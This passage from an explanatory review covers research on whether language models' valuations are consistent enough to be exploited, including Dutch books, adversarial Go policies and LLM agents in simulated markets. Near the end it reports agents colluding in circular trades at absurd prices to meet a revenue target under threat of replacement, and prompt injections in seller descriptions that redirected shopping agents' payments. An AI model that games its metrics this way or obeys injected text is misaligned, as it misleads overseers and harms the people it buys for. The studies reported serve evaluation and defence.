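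The robot at the start of this section illustrates their reply. It lost 6 points when it left the key behind, before the trader made any offer, so the trader didn't cause the loss. Without the trader, the robot would have finished with a tin worth 4. With the trader, it finished with a parcel worth 10, minus a fee of almost 6, which is slightly better. Through the fee, the trader collected almost all of the value the robot had already given up.

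Their reply doesn't cover every gap, though, since some wrong entries change none of the agent's choices. The robot that values having the key at 5 still fetches it, and the one that values being outside with the key at 8 still enters the room. These two robots may never lose a point on their own, but they lose 5 and 4 coins, respectively, when someone trades with them.

If the second robot had stored 11 instead of 8, it would have stayed outside with the key and ended up with a tin, losing 6 points with nobody else involved. Even a stored value of 8 can be wasteful if fetching a key uses battery charge. A robot that has missed its chance at the room would use a point's worth of charge to fetch a useless key, because it expects to gain 4.

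Wentworth and Lorell expect their theorem to extend to agents that are only close to optimal. If such an agent sometimes chooses X over Y and sometimes Y over X, their values can differ, but not by much. Small gaps therefore do limited harm to an agent acting alone. Suppose the robot values the starting position at 8.5, having the key at 9 and being in the room at 9.5, when all three should be 10. It still makes every move correctly and gets the parcel. But a trader could buy the starting position for 8.5, make the same three moves, sell the robot the parcel for 10, and repeat this on every run.

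## How consistent the valuations of language models are

Researchers check whether a language model's choices and stated prices are consistent with each other, because the model has no table of prices to look up. Models do very well on some of these checks and badly on others.

### Cycles among fixed outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 models' choices among 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. For each model, they picked about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

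The researchers looked for preference cycles in random sets of three outcomes. Cycles became rarer as models got larger, and appeared in less than 1% of the sets for the largest ones. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of the sets, because three pairwise choices can come out in eight ways and two of those are cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted 92% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50% for random answers. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the questions or translated them into six other languages.

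These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer ones pass the same kind of test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven recent models on four topics. On average, the utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

A trader needs only one cycle to exploit the model, though. There are about 20.7 million sets of three among 500 outcomes, so even if only 0.1% of them were cycles, there would be about 20,000. Many of these probably involve outcomes that the model values almost equally, in which case even a small fee would stop it from trading. A trader also can't sell some outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty.

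### A test of instrumental value

The 500 outcomes are mostly unrelated to each other, so ranking them gives little information about means and ends. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't. If he does, he has a 70% chance of a promotion with a higher salary and a 30% chance of burning out and leaving the company. If he doesn't, the chances are 20% and 80%.

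Suppose that only the final states matter, and that the promotion is worth 1 and burning out is worth 0. To be consistent, the value of working hard should equal the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Not working hard should be worth 0.2 by the same rule. The instrumental value of working hard is the difference, 0.5.

The researchers found the pair of final rewards whose value function best matched a model's utilities for all four states, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. Because the zero point and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, each process provides only two checks. In the process about work, for example, the utility of working hard should lie 70% of the way from that of burnout to that of promotion, and the utility of not working hard should lie 20% of the way. The whole test has 40 checks.

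More capable models had a lower loss. Its correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was −55.6%. Mazeika and colleagues then replaced the odds with unrealistic ones, so that working hard, for example, made a promotion less likely. The loss was much higher and no longer fell with capability (the correlation was 13.4%). They take this as evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

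The comparison with unrealistic odds shows that the good fit isn't automatic. The more capable models' utilities match how events usually unfold, but this doesn't establish that a model derives the value of hard work from the value of a promotion. People mostly write approvingly about hard work, and a model that had learned this approval directly would also rate hard work close to a promotion. Its utilities would also fit badly with the odds reversed. The two explanations could be told apart if hard work stopped leading to promotions, because a valuation learned directly would not change.

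The paper doesn't specify whether the models saw the odds. If they didn't, the unrealistic version is only a control. If they did, the high loss is a failure of instrumental reasoning, because a model that learns that hard work hurts Bob's chances should value hard work less. A better test would state the odds, vary them, and measure whether the value of each starting state changes in proportion to them.

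A correlation of −55.6% means that capability accounts for only about 31% of the variation in the loss between models. Every process ends after one step, with no decisions along the way, so the test can't detect errors that build up over a long plan. It is the most direct measurement of instrumental values in this group of studies, but it supports only the conclusion that larger models' valuations of some familiar first steps roughly fit their valuations of the usual results.

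If a model had a gap here, a trader could guarantee a profit by adding a side bet on the promotion, as with the robot's unreliable lock. This would work only if the model could own Bob's prospects, pay for them in units it values, and accept bets at its own odds. The experiment included no such trades.

### Making an option better

Utilities that fit a fixed list of outcomes may not carry over to slightly different outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning each statement they took from Mazeika and colleagues' list into a ladder of seven versions. The versions varied one feature of the statement from worst to best, with the original in the middle. A statement about a generator, for instance, could range from a poor one to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders and GPT-5.5 checked them, which left 100 of the original 146.

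The researchers then had the models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model that picks the average generator over a fixed statement half the time should pick a better generator at least as often. A ladder is strictly monotone against a fixed statement if the model never chooses a better version less often than the version before it. Across 16 model configurations, ladders were strictly monotone in only 59.5% of cases on average. Yet when models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time.

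Consistency therefore requires more than judging single pairs correctly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) distinguishes two requirements in its tests with investment portfolios. A model should prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, which can be checked one pair at a time, and its preferences should be transitive, which can only be checked across several pairs.

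Ajayi and colleagues tested six of the models with reasoning off and on, meaning without and with written thinking before the answer.

| Model | Strictly monotone, reasoning off | Strictly monotone, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

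Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. Size helped less. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning, and the smallest version with reasoning did better than the largest without it.

The measure is strict, because one small dip anywhere in six steps counts as a failure. If every step had the same independent chance of going wrong, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean that only about 8% of steps did. For GPT-5.4 without reasoning, the figure would be about 14%.

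Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart, but that can't explain most of GPT-5.4's reversals. Without reasoning, it got 99% of the direct comparisons right. Only 6 of the 21 pairs in a ladder are neighbours, so even if all its mistakes were among these, it misjudged at most 3.5% of the neighbouring pairs.

A model that ignores the changes altogether also gets a perfect score on this measure, because its choice rate never falls. This may have raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6, whose choice rates were unusually flat. With reasoning on, only 58% of its results showed a reliable trend in the order of the ladder, the lowest share of any configuration.

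The researchers also found more reversals on religion and personal freedom than on life and species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But they used only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

Some of these reversals would support a money pump. Suppose a model usually picks an average generator over a bicycle, the bicycle over an excellent generator, and the excellent generator over the average one. These preferences form a cycle, and a trader could charge a small fee for each swap. Now suppose the model picks the average generator over the bicycle 90% of the time and the excellent one over the bicycle 80% of the time. This also counts as a reversal, but the model still usually prefers both generators to the bicycle, so its usual choices contain no cycle. The pass rates don't separate the two kinds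 of reversal, so they overstate how often a trader could find a cycle.

### When the ranking is consistent but the prices are not

The choices in these tests show the order of an agent's preferences, but a trader also needs to know how much the agent would pay for each swap, and those amounts can be inconsistent even when the order is consistent. Suppose an agent will pay $10 to swap C for B, $10 to swap B for A, and $50 to swap C for A, and will accept the same amounts to reverse each swap. It ranks A above B and B above C, with no cycle. A trader can still charge it $50 to go from C to A, then pay it $10 to go back to B and another $10 to go back to C. The agent ends up with C again and $30 less than it started with.

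In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) looked for clashes like this in six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model a description of a person's preferences and asked it two kinds of questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. For an item question, the model estimated the most the person would pay for one item. For an exchange question, the model received two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

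If each item has a single dollar value, the two kinds of answers must agree. A person who would pay at most $200 for room A and $260 for room B should answer $60 to the exchange question when both rooms have the same listed price. The researchers asked every question 15 times and used the averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency.

Each model's questions fell into nine groups. For five of the six models, no set of dollar values could explain the answers in any group. For the other, Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. The closest values were typically off by 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions involved only three rooms and compared them in a different pattern, so the larger errors don't prove that models are worse at valuing hotels.

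The clearest disagreement was between answers to the item questions and answers to the exchange questions. Depending on the model, these differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of comparisons and favoured different offers in 2% to 13%. Answers about a direct exchange also disagreed with answers about the same exchange made in two steps in 6% to 69% of cases, though these differences were generally smaller.

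If an agent traded at the amounts in the model's answers, a conflict between a direct exchange and a two-step one would be enough to guarantee a loss, as with A, B and C. A conflict between the two kinds of questions would guarantee a loss only if the agent would also sell a room for the most it would pay for that room, and a buyer who names a maximum hasn't agreed to that. Suppose the model's answers put room A at $200 and room B at $260, but put the exchange of A for B at $100. A trader could charge the agent $100 to swap A for B, buy B back for $260, and sell it A for $200. The agent would have room A again and be $40 poorer. In either case, the loss would fall on the person the agent was shopping for.

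Mazeika and colleagues also report exchange rates, including one at which GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers didn't ask the model for these rates. They fitted a curve of utility against quantity for each good and calculated the rates from the curves. Rates calculated from a single set of utilities are consistent with each other largely by construction, so they can't show whether the model would give consistent rates if asked directly.

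### Choices that depend on the order of the options

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever option came first. It picked the money when the amount was raised to $10,000 and the car when the amount was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as a way to express indifference when the model isn't allowed to say it has no preference. They average the choices over both orders, so that this pattern counts as an even split, and the utilities they estimate then fit the choices much better.

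Averaging over both orders is a sensible way to estimate a utility, but it hides an order effect that a trader could exploit by choosing which option comes first. Suppose the model picks whichever option is listed first at every price from $2,500 to $3,500. The trader offers the car for $3,500 with the car listed first, then offers to buy it back for $2,500 with the money listed first. The model accepts both offers and loses $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues give only three prices for the car, so the width of this range is unknown. If it is wide, the model has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent, because an extra $100 would settle the choice for an indifferent model.

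In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between two tasks, shown in random order, and the models had to start on the task they picked. Some tasks were questions, mostly from Quora, and others were professional assignments. They counted preference cycles without averaging out the effect of the order. More capable models had fewer cycles among the questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles.

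Position had a large effect on some models. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two otherwise equal assignments by odds of 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 and was no longer statistically significant when calculated from ranks. The correlation for assignments was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Part of the apparent gain in consistency may therefore come from a decline in position bias.

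Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. This is the right choice for studying exploitation, since a trader can profit from a position bias as well as from an inconsistent ranking. But their experiment didn't test whether a model would pay to switch tasks, so a cycle shows only that a trader might be able to exploit the model.

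The models that reasoned before answering had weaker position biases. Their average bias on questions corresponds to odds of about 1.7 to 1, compared with 3.8 to 1 for the others. But many of the others were also older and less capable, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The ladder experiment is better evidence because it compared the same models with and without reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models with reasoning enabled complied more often with four axioms of rational choice, including completeness and transitivity.

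The studies disagree more sharply about capability. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were more consistent, while Ajayi and colleagues found no clear link. One reason is that the studies count different things as failures. A small dip in a choice rate is enough to fail a ladder, but it usually creates no cycle. Llama 3.1 8B was the least capable model Wang and colleagues tested, but 60.0% of its ladder results were strictly monotone, slightly more than for GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Another reason is that Wang and colleagues compared weak and strong models from ten companies, whereas the argument about size in the ladder study rests mainly on three versions of GPT-5.4, which may differ in training as well as size.

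### Noise or several rankings

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that the inconsistencies in models' answers are too regular to be only noise around a single ranking. Fitting one utility to each outcome treats them all as noise. They asked seven open models to compare every pair in four sets of 50 items. The questions were which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked each question in four wordings and with the items in both orders.

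The researchers' test assumes that a model has one ranking, with the same kind of noise on every item. If such a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule significantly more often than such noise would allow. This held even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

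That example is a real cycle, but choices can also break the rule without forming a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues' method allows the noise to differ between outcomes, and choices based on a single ranking can then break the rule. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B and 5 for C. The model would pick A over B 92% of the time, B over C 58% of the time, and A over C only 65% of the time. Chawla and colleagues have therefore shown that a single ranking with equal noise doesn't explain the choices, but they haven't shown that no single ranking could.

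The paper's explanation is that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses different ones at different times. Such a mixture can produce a cycle, as in voting. If a model uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it will pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. In most cases, a mixture predicted the models' choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

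The number of rankings varied without a clear pattern. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes. On factual questions, extra rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items rather than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues note that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

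Whether a trader could exploit such a model depends on how long it keeps to one ranking. If its ranking can change with each offer, the trader can repeat an offer until the model accepts. The model will pay to swap A for B under one ranking and pay to swap back under another, much like the couple who lost money although neither had cyclic preferences. No fixed number of offers guarantees a loss, but a loss becomes almost certain if the trader can keep making offers. Ordinary noise has the same effect if it is sometimes large enough to outweigh the trader's fee. A model that kept to one ranking for a whole conversation would be safe within that conversation. The experiment measured single answers rather than series of trades, so it doesn't show how long a model keeps to one ranking.

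### Whether models act on their stated valuations

A trader can profit only if a model acts on its valuations. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, and checked whether they named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so a little over 60% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferred outcomes as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect, although the fitted utilities predicted the same models' stated choices very well.

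*Represented but Not Used* (2026) finds a similar gap inside three models, which it tested in a grid world and on a simulated shopping site. The models' internal activity contained information about the future value of each action, but the models didn't reliably use it to choose. Intervening on that activity improved their behaviour. Such a model could have consistent valuations that a researcher can measure and still make choices that a trader could exploit. It could also give inconsistent prices and then not trade at them.

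## Exploitation of one AI agent by another

An agent can lose money to another agent because its valuations contradict each other, as in a money pump, or because it is wrong about the world, bargains badly or believes a lie. The robot with the locked room could lose coins in any of these ways.

| Why the robot loses | Example | Do its own prices guarantee the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory valuations | It buys a key for 6 coins and sells the same key back for 5 | Yes |
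| Mistaken valuations | It wrongly believes the lock is broken and sells a useful key for almost nothing | No |
| Weak bargaining | It pays 5 coins to enter the room when the trader would have accepted 1 | No |
| Deception | It buys a key that the trader falsely claims will open the door | No |

Only contradictory valuations make a money pump possible. A trader who profits from another agent's mistaken valuation relies on better information, and a deceiver creates that advantage by lying. A robot that bargains badly may still gain from the deal. For example, if entering a room is worth 6 points to the robot and each coin is worth 1 point, paying 5 coins leaves it 1 point better off, though paying 1 coin would have left it 5 points better off.

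### Dutch books against language models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured how much a bettor could make from contradictions in models' forecasts. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, which gave 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in certain ranges. They divided possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation above and below zero. They asked about every combination of these ranges except the empty one and the one that covers everything, which made 14 questions per stock-day. The model answered each question in a separate session, without access to its other answers.

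Andrews and Sarkar treated every probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 (the stake), and let the bettor take either side.

To look for a Dutch book, the bettor chooses 14 stakes, using a negative stake for a bet against an event. Each choice of stakes leads to four possible profits, one for each range the return could fall in. The bettor tries to make the lowest of these profits as high as possible, while keeping the sizes of the stakes adding up to $1. Each profit is a sum of stakes multiplied by known numbers, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. If the highest guaranteed profit is zero, these 14 forecasts contain no Dutch book.

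In one case, a model assigned a 40.00% chance to a small fall in a stock's price, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either of the two, although the separate chances add up to only 78.33%. A bettor's best strategy is to put a third of the stake on the fall, a third on the rise, and a third against the combined range. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps a third of the 3.34-point difference, or about 1.1% of the stake.

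The guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged about 0.2% of the stake. It was at least 0.1% on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15, and at least 1% on 6. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.005%. The profit equals the size of the correction the forecasts need, so on average, changing each of the 14 forecasts by at most about 0.2 percentage points would have made them consistent.

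That was the lowest average among the 15 models, and the highest was 19.9%, for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for most of their tests partly because it looked unusually consistent in early trials. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. More consistent models were usually more accurate too (the rank correlation was 0.91), but consistency doesn't require accuracy, since a forecaster who was certain every day that every stock would rise sharply would be perfectly consistent.

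### What changes the profit

The bettor could guarantee a larger profit when the questions were more closely linked logically. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about two stocks, adding 16 questions that each involved both stocks raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 percentage points. Part of this increase could come from having more questions, so they also compared sets of equal size. The more closely linked sets still gave higher profits, by about 0.1 points for two stocks and 0.2 points for two days.

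The prompt also affected the profit. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered it, while instructions for calculating the forecast or a news headline about the company raised it. Even the remark "I had coffee this morning, by the way" raised it. Two other irrelevant remarks, a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% and an expression of optimism, had the largest effects and could multiply the profit roughly tenfold.

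Random variation explains little of this model's inconsistency. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, and averaging the five answers reduced the profit only modestly. This stability would help a trader, who could expect to find the same contradiction again.

However, the profit almost disappeared when the model answered all 14 questions together. The contradictions are mostly between answers from separate sessions, so a trader would have to bet against copies of the model that set prices without access to each other's prices. A business that used one model to quote prices to many customers separately could be exploited this way.

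The calculation also leaves out trading costs, and nobody could actually place these bets. A cost of 0.2% of the stake would cancel the average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B, although a trader could still pick out the better days. At 0.5%, no more than 15 of the 100 stock-days would still be profitable on average, and at 1%, no more than 6. Against Mistral Small 3.2, however, a 1% cost would still leave a profit of almost 19% of the stake.

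### Whether anyone has run a repeated money pump

A Dutch book needs only one set of bets, but a repeated money pump needs an agent that keeps paying. Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed both Dutch books and money pumps against language models in 2025. A separate question is how many rounds a model will pay for when it can see its earlier losses. The preference measurements by Mazeika, Ford, Wang and their colleagues didn't involve a series of trades, and the market and negotiation experiments below didn't try to lead an agent around a preference cycle.

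In some settings, a trader would struggle to find a cycle. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, models ranked investment portfolios almost perfectly consistently. However, when a model was choosing between two portfolios, adding a third that was clearly worse than one of them could change how strongly the model preferred one to the other. This affected the model's choice only when it was nearly indifferent between the two, so a trader who used such a decoy would probably gain little from each trade.

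### Mistaken valuations in Go

The best-known case of one AI system exploiting another comes from Go. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Its neural network acts as a value function by estimating the chance of winning from any position, and KataGo searches through possible continuations to refine its choice of move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies, but otherwise could only make ordinary moves. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. With 10 million steps per move, which takes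 over an hour on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

The opponent plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

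KataGo loses these games because it misjudges intermediate positions. Its judgments also contradict each other, since a position can't be worth 99% of a win if the opponent can capture the decisive group on the next move. If KataGo traded positions at its own estimates, the opponent could sell KataGo the position just before the capture and buy it back for almost nothing afterwards, as in the trades on a local gap. Players don't trade positions in a game of Go, so the opponent exploits the mistake by capturing the group and winning.

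The trained opponent beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the trained opponent. This cycle in who wins doesn't imply that any player has cyclic preferences.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original opponent soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new opponents against these improved networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original design.

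| Defence | Search steps per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other attacks still used rings. KataGo's developer confirmed that the separately trained attacker and the attack on the vision transformer used rings, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research.

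The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps. *Beyond the Board* reports that a ring attack against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 steps but only 27% at 65,536. Even so, every defended program lost often to an opponent trained specifically against it, and training that opponent usually took much less computation than training the program. Tseng and colleagues suspect the underlying problem is that the programs learn mainly from games against themselves, so they rarely meet the positions a very different opponent would create. The newest network they tested is from May 2024, so these results don't show how well later Go programs would do.

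### Mispricing in a simulated stock market

Wrong valuations can lose an agent much less money when the other agents haven't trained to exploit them. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), language models traded a simulated stock for 30 rounds. Each round, the stock paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal chances, and cash earned 5% interest. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, and each share could be redeemed for 14 at the end, so the correct price was always 14.

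In markets where all the traders were copies of GPT-3.5, prices typically missed this value by about 5. Markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o missed it by less than 1. Three other markets mixed six models, with four copies of each. GPT-3.5's average final portfolio in these mixed markets was worth 674, compared with 690 for the best model and 669 for the worst, so errors in valuation did not automatically lead to exploitation. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three markets, which limited how much anyone could lose by trading at the market price. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might find more ways to exploit a weak trader.

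### Bargaining between unequal agents

The differences were much larger in *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), where agents had to negotiate their own prices. The experiment simulated a coffee trade with six firms over 90 days. Two farmers grew green beans, two roasters roasted them, and two retailers sold the coffee to consumers. Each firm was a separate language-model agent that started with $7,000 and tried to maximize its profit. Eight models took turns running one of the roasters, with three runs each, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

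| Model running the roaster | Average profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% |

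Both leaders sold their coffee at high prices, but only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also bought its beans cheaply. Its offers averaged 15% below the farmers' asking prices, compared with 2% to 9% for the other models. The farmers rejected more of these offers, but they also lowered their asking prices and ended up selling to it for about $4 per kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this advantage as largely a transfer from the farmers, since it added little to the market's total value.

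The farmers lost this money through weak bargaining. A farmer who accepts $4 still gains from the sale if that covers its costs, so its valuations need not be inconsistent. The farmers and the roaster were all Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the farmers ran at a lower reasoning setting. An agent can therefore do badly against another copy of the same model, although the roaster's extra reasoning and the farmers' lack of other buyers may have helped the roaster.

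Other studies find that weaker models do worse in negotiations. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied agents that buy and sell for consumers and shops, and concludes that users with less capable agents stand to lose significant amounts to stronger agents. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents bargained over supply contracts. The more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal would have.

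Signing such a contract is worse than weak bargaining, because the agent knows it would be better off without a deal and so acts against its own valuation. The contract could become part of a money pump if the agent would also pay to cancel it and then sign it again, but one bad contract alone is not a money pump.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that telling agents what the other side wanted didn't reliably get them better deals in negotiations over several issues. The agents represented these preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but they often conceded what the other side valued without getting something they valued in return. The opening offers also strongly influenced the final agreement. When the researchers required agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession, individual offers looked more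 strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

Models can also fail to use a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. Models acting as sellers with poor alternatives still opened with extremely high prices, though their position should have made them more willing to compromise. Overall, the models conceded more in strong positions than in weak ones.

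The rules of a market can make bargaining skill less important. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 auctions of this general type with each of two models. One always bid its true value, while the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close. In every trial, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most. The evidence is limited, since it covers only two models and the errors were small, but it suggests that a well-chosen auction can work even when a bidder doesn't follow the best strategy exactly.

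### First offers and false claims

Agents that buy things for people can also lose by not comparing offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft, simulated a market in which some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order that met all these requirements was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other order was worth nothing. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

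When a program supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit to customers. When agents had to search for themselves, showing them 100 search results instead of 3 reduced that benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

One likely reason is that the agents strongly favoured whichever business made the first proposal. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. The bias was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, accepting 60% of first proposals and 13.3% of third ones. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better price. The agents' behaviour resembles weak bargaining, because they accept an adequate offer without waiting to see whether a better one comes. The order of the offers affects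 an agent's choice, but the agent buys only once, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of trades.

Bansal and colleagues also tested deception by adding false claims to some businesses' descriptions. A restaurant might claim fake awards, invent thousands of satisfied customers or warn of food poisoning at its competitors. Some descriptions contained prompt injections, which are instructions disguised as coming from the system that runs the agent. One was an instruction for customers' agents to always choose a particular restaurant.

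Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and invented popularity also worked on the two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. The researchers wrote the false claims themselves, so the results measure how easily agents fall for deception, not how often selling agents would attempt it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

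A customer's agent that believes a restaurant's false claim to have won an award can still have consistent valuations, because it pays for the restaurant that would be the best choice if the claim were true. Protecting the agent requires checking sellers' claims or keeping sellers' text separate from the agent's instructions.

### Trades that went in a circle

In another part of *CoffeeBench*, two roasters sold each other the same kind of goods at absurd prices. The researchers had told both that they would be replaced unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, and that profit and all other measures were irrelevant. No model had reached that much revenue in 30 days without a target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four different models took turns running its rival.

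On the first day of one run, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the two firms each sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kilogram, with payment due in 90 days. Consumers would pay at most about $30 per kilogram. The trade would let each firm record $30,000 in revenue without making either richer. The table shows how many of the three runs in each condition included a circular trade at an inflated price.

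| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no final revaluation of stock | Profit target, with final revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trades also worked when the target was $8,000 in profit, as long as the accounts valued unsold stock at its purchase price. In one run, two GPT-6 Astra agents each sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost. Each recorded its sale as profit, and the kilogram it had bought counted as an asset worth $12,000. Revaluing the stock at market prices at the end removed most of this gain, and the trades became rare.

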